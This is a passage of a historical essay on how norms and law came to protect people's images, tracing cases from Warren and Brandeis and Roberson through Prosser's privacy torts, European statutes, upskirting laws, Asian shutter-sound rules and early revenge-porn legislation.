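Asking permission has survived only as a courtesy, and photographers sometimes don't ask until they want to circulate a picture they have already taken. The Royal Photographic Society's *RPS Guide to Street Photography* suggests taking people's details to share the pictures with them, and asking permission before entering one in a competition.

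### Familiarity, ownership or better manners?

The simplest explanation is that people got used to the camera. PetaPixel's article on the Brownie says that the public's sense of propriety relaxed as people became fascinated with the camera, but the only evidence it gives is the camera's popularity. Familiarity fits the milder complaints, such as the *Gazette*'s, but it fits poorly with what happened on the beaches. Bathers were among the first people to face hidden cameras, so they should have been among the first to stop minding, yet ten years after the incident of 1881 the women of Asbury Park were cheering a ban. Smithsonian magazine reports that more than a century later, a woman on a beach attacked a man assembling a camera drone and called him a "pervert".

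Ownership explains more, because people who take snapshots have a reason to tolerate other people's. Two friends with cameras can embarrass each other equally, which is why snapshooting worked as a game. The timing is also roughly right, since cameras became cheap only in 1900. But if the lower sales figures are correct, ownership had not spread far by 1905. It also seems to matter less between strangers. Vanderbilt could have bought any camera, but he still reached for his whip. The families in the Scarborough alley had much less chance to photograph the people who photographed them.

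Better manners are the hardest of the three to assess, because published rules are at least as much evidence that people were misbehaving as that they had stopped. The complaint of 1900 and the slum advice of 1902 suggest that amateurs were slow to improve. The people being photographed may have adapted more than the photographers, by posing, tidying their children or staying out of the water. That would have reduced the number of embarrassing photographs even if nobody had come to accept them.

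Standards of modesty also changed, for reasons that had little to do with cameras. The women at Asbury Park feared that photographs would show their legs, but within a few decades women were showing their legs on beaches anyway. A snapshot of a bather lost much of its power to shame her because of this change, not because people had grown used to photography.

Camera ownership seems to best explain why people accepted casual snapshots, though familiarity also helped when the worst outcome was a foolish expression. Neither did much to help the woman whom a man photographed out of spite after she had refused. *The Kodak Fiend*, Lauren Weinstein's post to a privacy mailing list, quotes the *Gazette*'s warning and concludes that since "we survived" the fiend, we will survive internet photography too. That is reasonable reassurance for anyone worried about looking silly in a photograph. But a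 synthetic nude of a classmate is more like the pictures that led women to give up bathing, and the public never came to accept taking those.

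## How law came to protect a person's image, 1890–1973

In 1890 a woman who found her portrait in a shop window or an advertisement had little chance of having it removed unless the photographer had broken a promise to her. No court in Britain or the United States had recognised a distinct right to control one's own picture. Over the next eighty years judges and legislators created several such rights, usually after one person's humiliation reached the newspapers. They were thinking mainly of real photographs, so it is partly guesswork how much these rights could have done about faked ones.

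### What Warren and Brandeis argued

In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, later a US Supreme Court justice, made the most famous argument for such a right. They tried to show that judges could protect privacy without waiting for a legislature, because courts had already been doing so for decades under other names.

Warren and Brandeis began with the history of the common law, the rules that English and American judges build up case by case. Early judges gave a remedy only for violence and for interference with land or goods. Later judges let people sue over threatened blows, smoke and noise, and damage to their reputation, and came to treat books and trademarks as property. Warren and Brandeis thought judges should now respond to "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise" by recognizing a right "to be let alone", a phrase they took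 from the judge Thomas Cooley.

"The Right to Privacy" (1890) argued that libel law couldn't protect privacy because it covers harm to a person's reputation, not to her feelings. A newspaper could make a family miserable by accurately describing their private life, but if the story didn't expose them to hatred or contempt, their misery alone gave them no grounds to sue.

Property law offered a closer precedent, since courts already stopped people from publishing other people's letters and usually said they were protecting the writer's property. Warren and Brandeis argued that the courts were actually protecting the writer's wish to keep the matter to himself. In their example, a man writes to his son that he did not dine with his wife on a certain day. A court would forbid a stranger who found the letter to publish either the letter or what it said. But that fact isn't a literary work, and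 nobody would pay for it, so property doesn't explain why the court would protect it.

Warren and Brandeis's main precedent was *Prince Albert v. Strange* (1849). Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made etchings for their own amusement, and a workman who printed them kept extra copies. These reached a man named Strange, who planned an exhibition and printed a catalogue describing the etchings. The court stopped both, even though copyright would not have prevented a written description. Warren and Brandeis concluded that such decisions rested on the principle of "an inviolate personality" rather than private property.

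The remaining legal grounds were contract and confidence. In *Pollard v. Photographic Co.* (1888), a woman had sat for her portrait at a commercial studio, which then put her picture on a Christmas card and displayed it for sale. An English judge ordered the studio to stop because it had breached her confidence and an implied term of their contract. During the hearing, he asked whether a photographer who had taken the negative "on the sly" could exhibit copies. Her lawyer conceded that there would then be no contract to enforce.

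Warren and Brandeis built on this concession. Contract law protected people well enough when hardly anyone could be photographed without sitting for a portrait. Once a stranger could take the picture secretly, its subject needed a right she could enforce against people she had never dealt with. She needed the protection of tort law, which lets people sue for civil wrongs even when there is no contract.

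"The Right to Privacy" proposed a right with limits. The right would not prevent publication of matters of legitimate public interest, so a newspaper could mention a stammer in a man running for Congress but not in his retiring neighbour. It would not cover statements made in court or in a legislature or, in most cases, spoken gossip. It would end once the subject published the facts or consented to their publication, though showing something privately to a few people would not count as publishing it. A publisher could not defend himself by proving that he meant no harm or that what he printed was true. The victim could claim damages for hurt feelings and, in a few cases, an injunction. The article also called for criminal penalties, which would require legislation.

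The rule that truth is no defence matters most for faked pictures. It could mean only that publishers lose a defence they had in libel cases, but Warren and Brandeis added that the right would prevent private life from "being depicted at all", whether accurately or not, which seems broad enough to include a pasted-together nude. *The Limits of Tort Privacy* (Richards, 2011) describes the tort as designed to target the media's disclosure of true, embarrassing facts. That is surely right about the main target, and nearly all of Warren and Brandeis's examples are true. But they also condemned descriptions of a woman's body "colored to suit a gross and depraved imagination". Their principle is close to Keren-Paz's view that false statements about a private subject are private too, though they never applied it to a composite.

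### Marion Manola's tights

In June 1890 the actress Marion Manola was appearing at the Broadway Theatre in New York in a role that required tights. According to a footnote in *The Right to Privacy*, she alleged that the company's manager, Stevens, and a photographer named Myers had secretly photographed her from one of the boxes, using a flash. Leebron (1991), in *The Right to Privacy's Place in the Intellectual History of Tort Law*, adds that the manager wanted the picture for an advertisement. Within a week of the first newspaper report, a judge issued a temporary injunction without hearing the other side. He set a date for arguments on whether to make it permanent, and nobody appeared to oppose it.

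Manola refused to let the manager turn a performance for people in a theatre into a picture that anyone could look at for as long as they liked. She could hardly have been objecting to being seen in tights, since her audience saw her in them at every performance. Nissenbaum would say that both the recipients and the terms on which they saw her had changed.

The case was a weak precedent because nobody had argued the other side and the official law reports didn't include it. Leebron points out that it came six months before Warren and Brandeis's article and helped to prompt it, although the law professor William Prosser implied in 1960 that it was the first case to follow the article.

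### Cameras, gossip or studio portraits?

Prosser was also responsible for the most popular story about the article's origin, that Warren was angry at how newspapers had covered his daughter's wedding. Leebron regards the story as discredited. Warren married in 1883, so any daughter of his would have been a small child at the time.

Leebron points instead to the Manola case and to an essay that the editor E. L. Godkin published in *Scribner's Magazine* in July 1890. Godkin thought everyone had a natural right to decide how much the public should know of his thoughts, habits and family life, and he blamed newspapers for violating that right. He saw only one remedy, which was to make intrusive editors social outcasts, and he didn't expect it to work while journalism rewarded profit above all else.

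Warren and Brandeis's longest complaint was about newspapers, which they accused of turning gossip into a trade and filling column after column with details of people's sexual relations. They wrote far less about pictures. They called a ban on publishing a private person's portrait the "simplest case" for the right to privacy they proposed, but thought protection against press discussion of private affairs would matter more.

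Neither of their photographic cases involved an amateur with a hand camera, although the Kodak had been on sale for two years. A studio took Pollard's portrait, and a professional with a flash photographed Manola. Both women objected to what a business wanted to do with the picture.

People had been worrying about the trade in portraits for some time. In the 1870s some clients of William Notman's large Montreal studio asked it to restrict the sale of their pictures, and in 1874 his staff noted beside the portrait of a Miss Molson that they should sell copies only to her family. Smithsonian magazine describes collectors picking up photographs of strangers in junk shops, from vending machines and in cigarette packets. Advertisers wanted pictures of respectable women, but stock photographs and commercial models didn't exist yet, so they bought portraits from photographers without telling the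 sitters.

Early in 1890, a letter to *The Nation* headed "The Photograph Nuisance" proposed punishing anyone who sold a photograph without the sitter's consent or used it in an advertisement. Its writer, whom Leebron takes to be a lawyer, also suggested that the common law on private letters might already provide a remedy. Warren and Brandeis based their argument on that law a few months later.

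Gossip probably annoyed Warren and Brandeis most, and the hand camera mattered more to their argument than to their motives. Without secret photography, a judge could have replied that contract law already gave people enough protection. But the cases of the next two decades were mostly about advertisements, so the portrait trade influenced the law most.

### "Flour of the Family"

Abigail Roberson, a teenager in Rochester, New York, had photographs taken at a studio. According to Gordan and Kornstein (2006), in *Judicial Notice*, her boyfriend told her that a friend of his was going to make a portrait from them. The Franklin Mills Company then printed her profile on about 25,000 flour advertisements, under the words "Flour of the Family", which were displayed in shops, warehouses and saloons. In her complaint, she said that people who recognised her had jeered at her, and that the shock had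 put her in bed under a doctor's care. She sued for $15,000 and an order to stop the advertisements.

Two lower courts sided with her, but in June 1902 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, rejected her claim by four votes to three in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (1902). Chief Judge Alton Parker, writing for the majority, found no precedent for a right of privacy. He called Warren and Brandeis's article "clever", though he gave it almost the same title as Godkin's essay. He read *Prince Albert v. Strange* as a case only about property and a workman's breach of trust.

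Parker worried more about where such a right would end. He reasoned that if Roberson could stop a flour company from printing her face, she could also stop a newspaper from printing it, then stop a written description of her, and then a spoken remark about her looks. The result would be litigation "bordering upon the absurd". He thought a legislature could arbitrarily limit the right to advertising, while a court had to apply its principle to every case it covered. This was a reasonable point about judges, though Warren and Brandeis had suggested several limits. Parker weakened his case by remarking that other people would have "appreciated the compliment to their beauty".

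He still allowed for a libel claim if a picture exposed someone to contempt or ridicule, and he thought the "manner or posture" in which it showed her might be enough. On that reasoning, a woman could probably have sued in 1902 if a photographer had pasted her head onto a naked body. Roberson couldn't sue for libel because her portrait was a good likeness and showed her decently dressed.

The decision was very unpopular. Herrick's *A Historical Retrospective on New York's Right of Privacy Law* quotes a *New York Times* editorial of August 1902 that called using a girl's picture in this way a "savage and horrible practice". The criticism led Judge Denis O'Brien, one of the majority, to defend the ruling in the *Columbia Law Review*, which judges almost never do. He doubted that the law could regulate such feelings without doing more harm than good. He also thought that protecting a woman's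 beauty, her "earthly crown", with rules meant for land and goods would degrade it.

The New York legislature took up Parker's suggestion at its next session. Its 1903 statute made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and let that person sue for damages and an injunction. The statute was close to the bill that photographers had fought in 1888, except that it also protected men. But by 1903 there was a well-known, sympathetic victim, and the state's highest court had practically asked for a law.

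The statute covered complaints like Roberson's and very few others. A newspaper could still print a stranger's picture with its news, and the statute did not apply to a man who passed a picture around to humiliate someone, because he was not using it for advertising or trade. New York's courts have kept strictly to these limits ever since. Gordan and Kornstein report that the Court of Appeals was still citing *Roberson* in 2000 to deny that the state has any common-law right of privacy.

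When Parker ran for president in 1904 and demanded that photographers leave him alone, Roberson wrote to remind him that "you have no such right as that which you assert". She added that a poor girl who had never sought publicity had a better claim to privacy than a man who wanted to be president. The *New York Times* printed her letter on its front page.

### Two other advertisements

The Supreme Court of Georgia ruled the other way in 1905. Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, had found his photograph in a newspaper advertisement for life insurance, beside a picture of a sickly, badly dressed man who had supposedly failed to buy any. The text under Pavesich's picture quoted him praising his policies, although he had none with the company. The company's agent had obtained the negative from a local photographer.

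In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905), the Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously let Pavesich sue for both invasion of privacy and libel. Justice Cobb admitted that there was no precedent, but he argued that judges must leave a claim to legislators only if it is new in principle, not if it applies an old principle to new facts. He traced the old principle to natural law and to Roman law, which made it a legal wrong even to follow a respectable woman about. He reasoned that personal liberty includes choosing when to appear in public, and therefore also choosing not to.

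Two of his points apply well beyond insurance. One was that nobody may exhibit a person's body without consent unless the law requires it, and the other was that someone who gives up privacy for one purpose, or to one group of people, has not given it up for every purpose and to everyone. Many modern complaints about intimate images rest on the same argument. Most other American courts that considered the matter eventually followed Georgia, and by 1960 a common-law right of privacy existed in 26 states and the District of Columbia.

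Elizabeth Peck relied on the older law of libel. According to Smithsonian magazine, she was a widow who had her portrait taken in a small Iowa town in 1904, and the photographer sold the negatives to the makers of Duffy's Pure Malt Whiskey. They published her picture with a testimonial from a nurse, "Mrs. A. Schuman", who said she had long used the whiskey and given it to her patients. Peck was not a nurse and didn't drink.

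Peck sued a newspaper that had printed the advertisement, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Peck v. Tribune Co* (1909) that her case could go to a jury. The wrong name was no defence, because readers would take the words under a portrait to be those of the person it showed. An honest mistake was no defence either. Peck didn't have to prove that everybody thinks less of a woman who drinks whiskey, only that the advertisement might hurt her in the eyes of "an important and respectable part of the community". The court expressly left undecided whether publishing someone's picture without permission is a wrong in itself.

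Libel worked for Peck because the advertisement misrepresented her, as a convincing faked nude would misrepresent its victim. But a libel claim over a faked nude is stronger when the public thinks worse of women who pose naked, so the victim has to argue that people would despise her if the picture were real. Libel also offers little against a composite that nobody believes. To challenge one, she would need the right that the justices had declined to consider.

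### Prosser's four torts

By the middle of the twentieth century, American courts had decided hundreds of privacy cases without agreeing on what privacy was. In a 1960 article, Prosser sorted the cases into four torts (Richards and Solove, 2010). The American Law Institute adopted his scheme in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of the law for judges.

Intrusion covers an unreasonable invasion of someone's seclusion, whether or not the intruder publishes anything. In the Michigan case *De May v. Roberts* (1881), a doctor brought a young man with no medical training to the bedside of a woman giving birth. She assumed he was a medical assistant. A hidden camera in a bedroom is the same kind of intrusion. Cutting up a portrait to forge a picture is not intrusion if the forger bought the portrait or was given it.

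The tort of public disclosure of private facts is the closest to what Warren and Brandeis had in mind. The legal historian Samantha Barbas describes the case of William Sidis, a child prodigy whom the *New Yorker* tracked down in 1937, long after he had withdrawn from public life. The article was accurate, and Sidis lost his privacy claim in 1940 because the court thought the public still had a legitimate interest in him. This tort is of little use against a faked picture. It requires the disclosed facts to be true, according to *J385*, a set of University of Oregon course notes on communication law, so a forger could defend himself by proving that the picture was fake.

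The tort of false light fits better. The plaintiff in *Leverton v. Curtis Publishing Co.* (1951) was ten when a newspaper photographed her just after a careless driver hit her. Nearly two years later, the *Saturday Evening Post* used the photograph to illustrate "They Ask to Be Killed", an article on reckless pedestrians. The picture was real, but it now suggested that the accident was her fault, and she won. A fake nude that viewers take to be real also gives a highly offensive false impression of its subject, but a crude composite or a labelled fake may not. The tort also requires "publicity", so a man who showed the picture to one or two friends would probably not be liable.

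Appropriation is the taking of someone's name or likeness, as in *Pavesich*. It doesn't depend on fooling anyone, so it is the only one of the four torts that could easily cover an image viewers know is fake. But the Oregon notes describe appropriation as commercial use, so it has the same gap as the bill of 1888 and would probably not cover a faked nude made out of spite, though some states interpret the tort more broadly.

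So in 1960 a woman could have sued over some fabricated nudes of herself, if they were convincing and widely published or if someone was making money from them. The gaps come partly from how Prosser divided the subject. Richards and Solove cite a 1964 reply to him by Edward Bloustein, who thought all these cases involved a single wrong, an affront to human dignity. A court that agreed with Bloustein would not have needed to ask whether a faked nude was true, believable or profitable.

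Prosser's fourth category also had a commercial offshoot. In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953), two companies that sold baseball players' pictures with chewing gum fought over the rights to them. Haelan had paid for exclusive rights, but Topps argued that a player's right of privacy protected only his feelings, so he couldn't sell it. The federal appeals court in New York held that a player also has a right in the "publicity value" of his photograph, separate from privacy. This became the right of publicity, which some legislators now propose to use against AI fakes. It was designed for players who wanted to be paid for the use of their pictures, whereas Roberson had wanted to keep her face off the packaging. It is therefore less suited to most people, whose likenesses have no market price.

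### Twenty-five feet from Jacqueline Onassis

None of this stopped anyone from photographing strangers in the street. *Galella v. Onassis* (1973) shows that American judges would impose only limited restrictions, even on a photographer who had behaved outrageously.

Ron Galella made his living from pictures of Jacqueline Onassis, the widow of President Kennedy. He jumped in front of her son's bicycle in Central Park, steered a motorboat close to her while she swam, and bribed doormen to tell him where the family was going. After Secret Service agents arrested him, he sued her and the agents, and she countersued. Galella argued that the First Amendment protected him because he was gathering news. The trial judge ordered him to stay 50 yards away from her and 75 yards from her children.

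The appeals court held that the First Amendment did not allow Galella to commit crimes and torts while pursuing photographs. It also accepted that Onassis was a public figure whom the press could cover, and it cut the distances he had to keep to 25 feet from her and 30 feet from the children. He could still photograph her and sell the pictures, but he was not to touch her, block her path, endanger her or behave in ways likely to frighten her.

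The order restricted the photographer's movements more than his photography. An unobtrusive photographer with a long lens could have taken just as many pictures of Onassis without violating it. The order is a good example of accommodation, with limits that a police officer could measure. But such an order would not protect someone from a harasser who never comes near her.

### Deathbeds in France and Germany

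French judges had dealt with the question much earlier. When the actress Rachel died in January 1858, her sister commissioned photographs of her on her deathbed, meaning to keep them in the family. The artist Frédérique O'Connell made a drawing from them, which went on sale. That June a Paris court ordered the seizure of the drawing and its copies. It held that nobody may publish an image of a person on their deathbed without the family's consent, however famous the person was. The ruling applied even though O'Connell had drawn the picture by hand.

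The ruling rested on respect for a grieving family, so it didn't directly give living people a right over their pictures, which French courts developed later. In 1868 a press law made it an offence for a periodical to publish facts about someone's private life, and Warren and Brandeis remarked in passing that the right to privacy had "already found expression in the law of France".

In 1970 France went further than any American court had. It wrote respect for private life into its Civil Code and made it a crime to photograph someone in a private place without consent. It also addressed fabrication by making it a crime to publish a montage of a person's words or image without consent, unless it was obviously a montage or the publisher said so. The law therefore covered a faked nude that could pass for real but not one that was obviously or admittedly fake, as if the only harm were misleading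 viewers.

Germany's law also grew out of a deathbed photograph. A few hours after the former chancellor Otto von Bismarck died in July 1898, two photographers who had bribed one of his employees got into his room at night and photographed his body with a flash. His children sued, and the supreme court ruled in their favour in 1899. Because German law had no right to one's own image, the court had to rely on the photographers' trespass, an argument that would not have applied to a picture taken from the road.

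A 1907 statute filled the gap by prohibiting anyone from distributing or publicly displaying a person's likeness without that person's consent, or the family's for ten years after death. It made exceptions for people in current events, crowds and processions, and passers-by who happened to appear in a view of a place, but these did not apply if the subject had a legitimate interest at stake.

New York had prohibited publishing a person's picture only for advertising or trade, whereas Germany prohibited all publication unless an exception applied. As worded, the German statute should also have covered publishing a composite nude in which a woman was recognisable, whether or not anyone believed the image was real or made money from it. The statute did not address making the picture or keeping it privately.

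### The delay, and who was left out

How slow the law was depends on when one starts counting. New York's statute came 64 years after photography became public and 15 years after the Kodak, but less than a year after Roberson lost. The French court ruled within six months of Rachel's death, and Manola had her injunction within a week. Judges and legislators could act quickly once they saw a well-known or appealing victim. Most of the delay came before such a victim appeared, with a complaint that didn't sound trivial to the men who would decide it.

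Because the law developed in response to cases, those cases also shaped what it covered. Roberson, Pavesich and Peck all complained about advertisers, who were easy to identify and had money. The protection that followed was strongest against companies and weakest against acquaintances. Faked nudes also had victims, but no similar case forced an American court or legislature to deal with them. Smithsonian magazine mentions that in 1888 the anti-vice campaigner Anthony Comstock arrested an amateur photographer for selling pictures that put "the heads of innocent women" on other women's naked bodies. This may well be the Brown case again. The arrest gave the women no say over what happened to the pictures.

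The women could have sued for libel, but each would have had to identify herself publicly as the woman in the picture. Roberson took that risk when she sued over a respectable portrait. The case made her famous, and magazines still print the flour advertisement with her name underneath.

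## Hidden filming and leaked intimate photographs, 1964–2022

In October 1961 Flora Bell Graham took her two young sons to the county fair in Cullman, Alabama. They were afraid to go into the fun house alone, so she went with them, and on the way out jets of air blew her dress up to her waist. A newspaper photographer took a picture at that moment, and four days later the *Daily Times Democrat* printed it on its front page. Her back was mostly to the camera, but her sons were in the picture and people who knew her recognised her. She sued, and a jury awarded her $4,166.

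The newspaper appealed, arguing that the picture was news and that Graham had been part of a public scene. In *Daily Times Democrat v. Graham* (1964), the Supreme Court of Alabama accepted that a photographer may lawfully include people in a public scene as they ordinarily appear. But it thought it would be "illogical, wrong, and unjust" for a woman to lose her privacy because an accident happened to her in public. Graham had chosen to let people at the fair see her in a dress, but not to let them, let alone the newspaper's 5,000 or so buyers, see under it.

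The ruling concerned a newspaper that published a picture. It did not settle what should happen to a man who takes such a picture and keeps it, or who shares one that a woman posed for willingly. Both problems grew as ordinary people became able to make intimate pictures without anyone else seeing them.

### Cameras without a laboratory

For most of the twentieth century, amateurs had to hand their film to strangers for developing, as the first Kodak owners had. Laboratory staff could refuse to print a nude, keep a copy or call the police. This must have discouraged both voyeurs and couples who wanted intimate pictures of each other.

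Polaroid's instant camera, on sale from 1948, produced a finished print in about a minute without a laboratory. It usually left no negative, so an ex-boyfriend could show a Polaroid to his friends but couldn't easily give them copies. Camcorders arrived in the early 1980s, and anyone with two video recorders could duplicate a tape, though people still had to deliver the copies by hand or by post. Camera phones made physical delivery unnecessary. Engadget's *Japan's noisy iPhone problem* (2016) dates the first phones that could take a photograph and send it electronically to 2000, in Japan.

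Leaks began well before that. In the late 1970s a Texan photographed his wife, LaJuan Wood, naked on a camping trip, and the couple kept the prints in a bedroom drawer. A neighbour stole some and sent them, with a forged consent form and an invented sexual fantasy, to *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine that invited readers to submit pictures. *Hustler* published one in 1980. Wood won $150,000 for false light, one of Prosser's four privacy torts, because the magazine had attributed the fantasy to her. By the mid-1980s such cases were common enough that Colker's *Published Consentless Sexual Portrayals* proposed a legal framework for them. Only the name "revenge porn" and the websites can have been new when the law student Adrienne Kitchen, in an article from about 2014, called it "virtually unheard of only four years ago".

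### Upskirting and changing rooms

Susan Wilson of Monroe, Louisiana, traced camera equipment in her attic to small holes in the ceilings of her house. A neighbour had been watching her family for months, and Louisiana had no law against it. The House Judiciary Committee described her case in *Video Voyeurism Prevention Act of 2003* (2004), a report recommending a federal law. The committee was also worried about phone cameras and about "upskirting", or secretly photographing under a woman's clothes.

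The Act, which became law in December 2004, criminalized capturing an image of someone's naked or underwear-clad private parts without consent if that person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. A person had that expectation if she could reasonably think it safe to undress, or if she could reasonably think that those parts of her body were hidden from the public, even in a public place. The second rule gave a woman on an escalator much the same protection that Alabama had given Graham. The penalty was up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $100,000, or both.

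The Act applied only on federal property such as national parks, though the committee hoped that states would copy it. The Congressional Budget Office expected few cases. According to an Associated Press report in the Washington Times (2004), phone voyeurism probably wouldn't be a high priority for the FBI. The report quoted a civil liberties lawyer who said that victims now had protection "at least in theory".

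States had already found that laws written for peeping Toms didn't fit upskirting. Washington's supreme court ruled in 2002 that the state's voyeurism law did not cover it in public places, and the legislature amended the law the next year. Massachusetts passed a law in 2004 with a similar gap. In August 2010, two passengers on a Boston trolley separately reported Michael Robertson for pointing his phone at women's crotches. The next day, a police officer in a dress sat opposite him as a decoy, and he filmed her for about a minute from two or three feet away.

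In *Commonwealth vs. Michael Robertson* (2014), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled that a state law against secretly photographing a person "who is nude or partially nude" did not cover photographing up a clothed woman's skirt. Prosecutors had argued that the women were partially nude because Robertson's pictures would have exposed them. The judges rejected this reading because the wording described the person, not the picture, and a woman wearing a skirt is dressed. They still called it "eminently reasonable" for a woman to expect that no stranger would photograph up her skirt.

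The judges ruled on Wednesday 5 March. Both houses passed a bill the next day, the Senate by 39 votes to none, and the governor signed it on Friday. "It shows they can do it when they want to," he said, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. upskirt photos now illegal as lawmakers keep their promise*. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Relative to Unlawful Sexual Surveillance* covers intimate parts "whether naked or covered by clothing or undergarments". The Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Commonwealth v. Nascimento* (2017) upheld a conviction under the act for filming in public.

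The norm against looking up women's skirts was much older than any of these laws, and hardly anybody in these disputes defended the practice. Legislators had written their laws for an earlier kind of voyeur, who watched through a bedroom window. The law lagged mostly because of this wording, and legislators changed it quickly once a court exposed the gap.

A broader law was harder to draft. Texas had made it a crime to photograph anyone without consent in order to arouse sexual desire, and prosecutors used the law against a man who had photographed people in swimsuits at a water park. The state's highest criminal court struck the provision down in 2014 because it punished people for what they were thinking while they took otherwise lawful pictures. The replacement law covers intimate areas and places like bathrooms, so it still allows roughly the kind of photography that the women of Asbury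 Park complained about in 1891.

Changing rooms had stricter rules, but most came from the people who ran the buildings. From about 2003, gyms and swimming pools in several countries banned camera phones from their changing rooms. Shopkeepers sometimes wanted cameras there to catch thieves. The 2004 Massachusetts law let a shop film its customers undressing if it posted conspicuous warning signs, and the emergency law of 2014 did not change this exemption.

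England and Wales made upskirting a specific offence only after a campaign. In 2017, a man photographed up Gina Martin's skirt at a London music festival. She seized his phone and took it to the police, who told her they could do little. In June 2018, a member of parliament blocked the first bill by shouting "object", which caused widespread outrage. He later said he disliked the procedure, not the bill's aim. The UK government (2019) announced that the new offence would apply from 12 April 2019, with a maximum sentence of two years. Scotland had made upskirting a specific offence nine years earlier, in 2010 (Scottish Government, *Prosecutions and Convictions for 'Upskirting' 2011-2019*, 2019).

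Dearden reports in *Four men jailed for upskirting in first year of law* that courts convicted 16 men of 48 offences in the law's first year, amid concern that women weren't reporting incidents because they didn't know about the law. Over the next 15 months, prosecutors brought cases against 46 men and a boy for 128 offences, many of them in supermarkets. According to the Jersey Evening Post, 15 of the men also faced charges for other sexual crimes, including child abuse. These numbers are tiny for a population of about 60 million, and they depend more on how often women notice and report a camera than on how often men use one.

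### Does a shutter sound deter anyone?

Japan and South Korea tried to enforce the norm against hidden filming through the design of the phone. Tai reports in the South China Morning Post that Kyocera, which made the first Japanese camera phone, learned almost immediately that some customers were using it to photograph up women's skirts. A year later the company relaunched it with a shutter sound that users couldn't turn off. Japanese law doesn't require the sound, but mobile carriers ask manufacturers to include it. A spokesman for one carrier, SoftBank, told Engadget that the aim was to prevent uses "offensive to public morals".

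South Korea adopted its rule in May 2004. The Asia Business Daily's *Phone with 'Chalkak' Sound to Prevent Hidden Cameras* explains that phones must make a sound of 60 to 68 decibels when they start taking a photograph or video, even in silent mode. That is about as loud as conversation, so it may well go unheard on a busy station platform. A ministry helped introduce the rule, but it is formally a private industry standard, and the government says it can't order the industry to drop the standard.

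There is little sign that the shutter sound deters hidden filming. Japanese police recorded 1,741 cases of illicit photography in 2010, 1.6 times as many as five years earlier, according to The Next Web's *Silent camera apps blamed for increased voyeurism in Japan* (2011). Unseen Japan's *More Kids in Japan are Committing Nonconsensual Photography* reports 5,737 cases for 2022 and 6,933 for 2023. In 2025 police made a record 9,237 arrests for voyeurism, according to CP24 (2026). Korean police detect more than 5,000 cases of illegal filming a year.

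These figures don't prove that the sound is useless. Far more people own a good camera than in 2005, and a national law in 2023 widened the offence in Japan. The sound could even raise the count, since it is meant to alert the victim, which can help police arrest the man filming her. Nobody seems to have tested the sound's effect by comparing similar places with and without it.

The best hint is which cameras offenders used. Engadget cites a Japanese television report that 64 percent of camera voyeurs in Tokyo had used phones. The remaining 36 percent is a large share given how few people carry a second camera, and some of those offenders may have been avoiding the shutter sound. Phone users could also avoid it by installing a silent camera app. One man arrested in the Korean city of Gimhae had used such an app to take about 500 pictures up women's skirts. The sound probably deters impulsive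 offenders more than those who plan ahead.

The mandatory camera shutter sound also annoys honest users. In an official online survey in 2023, 85.6 percent of 3,683 South Koreans wanted to be able to turn it off, many because it disturbed babies or people in libraries. People annoyed by the sound were probably more likely to respond, so the survey is poor evidence of public opinion. But it does show the weakness of a rule that inconveniences millions of honest users to warn a much smaller number of victims.

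Korean legislators had less success regulating the cameras themselves. The Straits Times' *Why Korea's push to regulate hidden cameras stalled* (2026) describes a series of bills from 2015 onwards to control the sale of cameras disguised as pens or buttons. A 2022 bill would have required owners to register them, but it lapsed. Businesses worried about the effect on the market, and critics worried about individual freedom. Retired professor Lee Yoon-ho adds that lawmakers "were not the victims themselves". The government returned to the issue in November 2026, after the top scorer in a national exam for tax accountants admitted to cheating with a miniature camera.

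Women had been complaining about the same devices for a decade. Human Rights Watch credits protests in 2018 with some reforms, but describes police who turn victims away and judges who often impose only a fine. The Star's *Public toilets to get spycam detectors* (2026) reports that police found 1,457 cases of illegal filming in public toilets between 2021 and 2023, and that a law passed in July 2026 adds camera detectors to the safety equipment local authorities must install there. Lawmakers also want wearable cameras to have a recording signal that users can't disable, but in *New bills target stealth recording with AI glasses*, Jung (2026) quotes them as admitting that products to cover or disable existing signals are already on sale.

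### Pictures given in confidence

Franks (2014) points out in *Criminalizing Revenge Porn*, a short guide for legislators, that even strong voyeurism laws protected only people photographed without their knowledge or consent. A woman who had posed for a picture or taken it herself, then given it to a partner for private use, had no protection when he shared it with others. Most legislatures had regulated how intimate images were captured but not how they were circulated.

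New Jersey was an early exception. Its 2004 law against secret filming also made it a crime to disclose a nude or sexual picture of someone without their consent, even if they had agreed to be photographed. The maximum sentence was five years. Very few states passed similar laws in the next nine years.

The pressure came from websites such as IsAnyoneUp, which Hunter Moore founded in 2010. It published nude pictures that users submitted, often with the subject's name and a link to her Facebook page. *It's Time for Revenge Porn to Get a Taste of Its Own Medicine* (2014) cites a study of 1,244 people in which more than half reported that their naked photographs had appeared beside their full name and social network profile. A leaked Polaroid had embarrassed a woman among people who knew her ex-boyfriend, but now an employer could find the picture by searching for her name online.

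Prosecutors could sometimes convict offenders under older laws written for other offences. A New Zealand court convicted Joshua Ashby in 2010 of distributing an "indecent model or object" after he posted a naked picture of his ex-girlfriend on Facebook, which made his crime an offence against public decency rather than against her. In the United States, Moore went to prison for paying a man to hack into people's email accounts for pictures, not for publishing them. If his users had supplied every picture, prosecutors might have had no case.

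In *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (2014), the law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks made the best-known case for making revenge porn a specific crime. They argued that civil remedies were an ineffective deterrent, since victims and websites were multiplying. A lawsuit cost more than most victims could afford, and many defendants had no money to pay damages. American law also protected websites from most claims over what their users posted. Copyright let a woman demand the removal of pictures she had taken herself, but not those her boyfriend had taken. Suing under her own name also drew attention to the pictures, a problem that women in faked nudes had faced a century earlier.

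California's law of October 2013 applied only if the person who distributed an intimate picture had also taken it, so it did not protect people whose ex-partners had posted their selfies. The legislature extended the law to cover selfies the following year.

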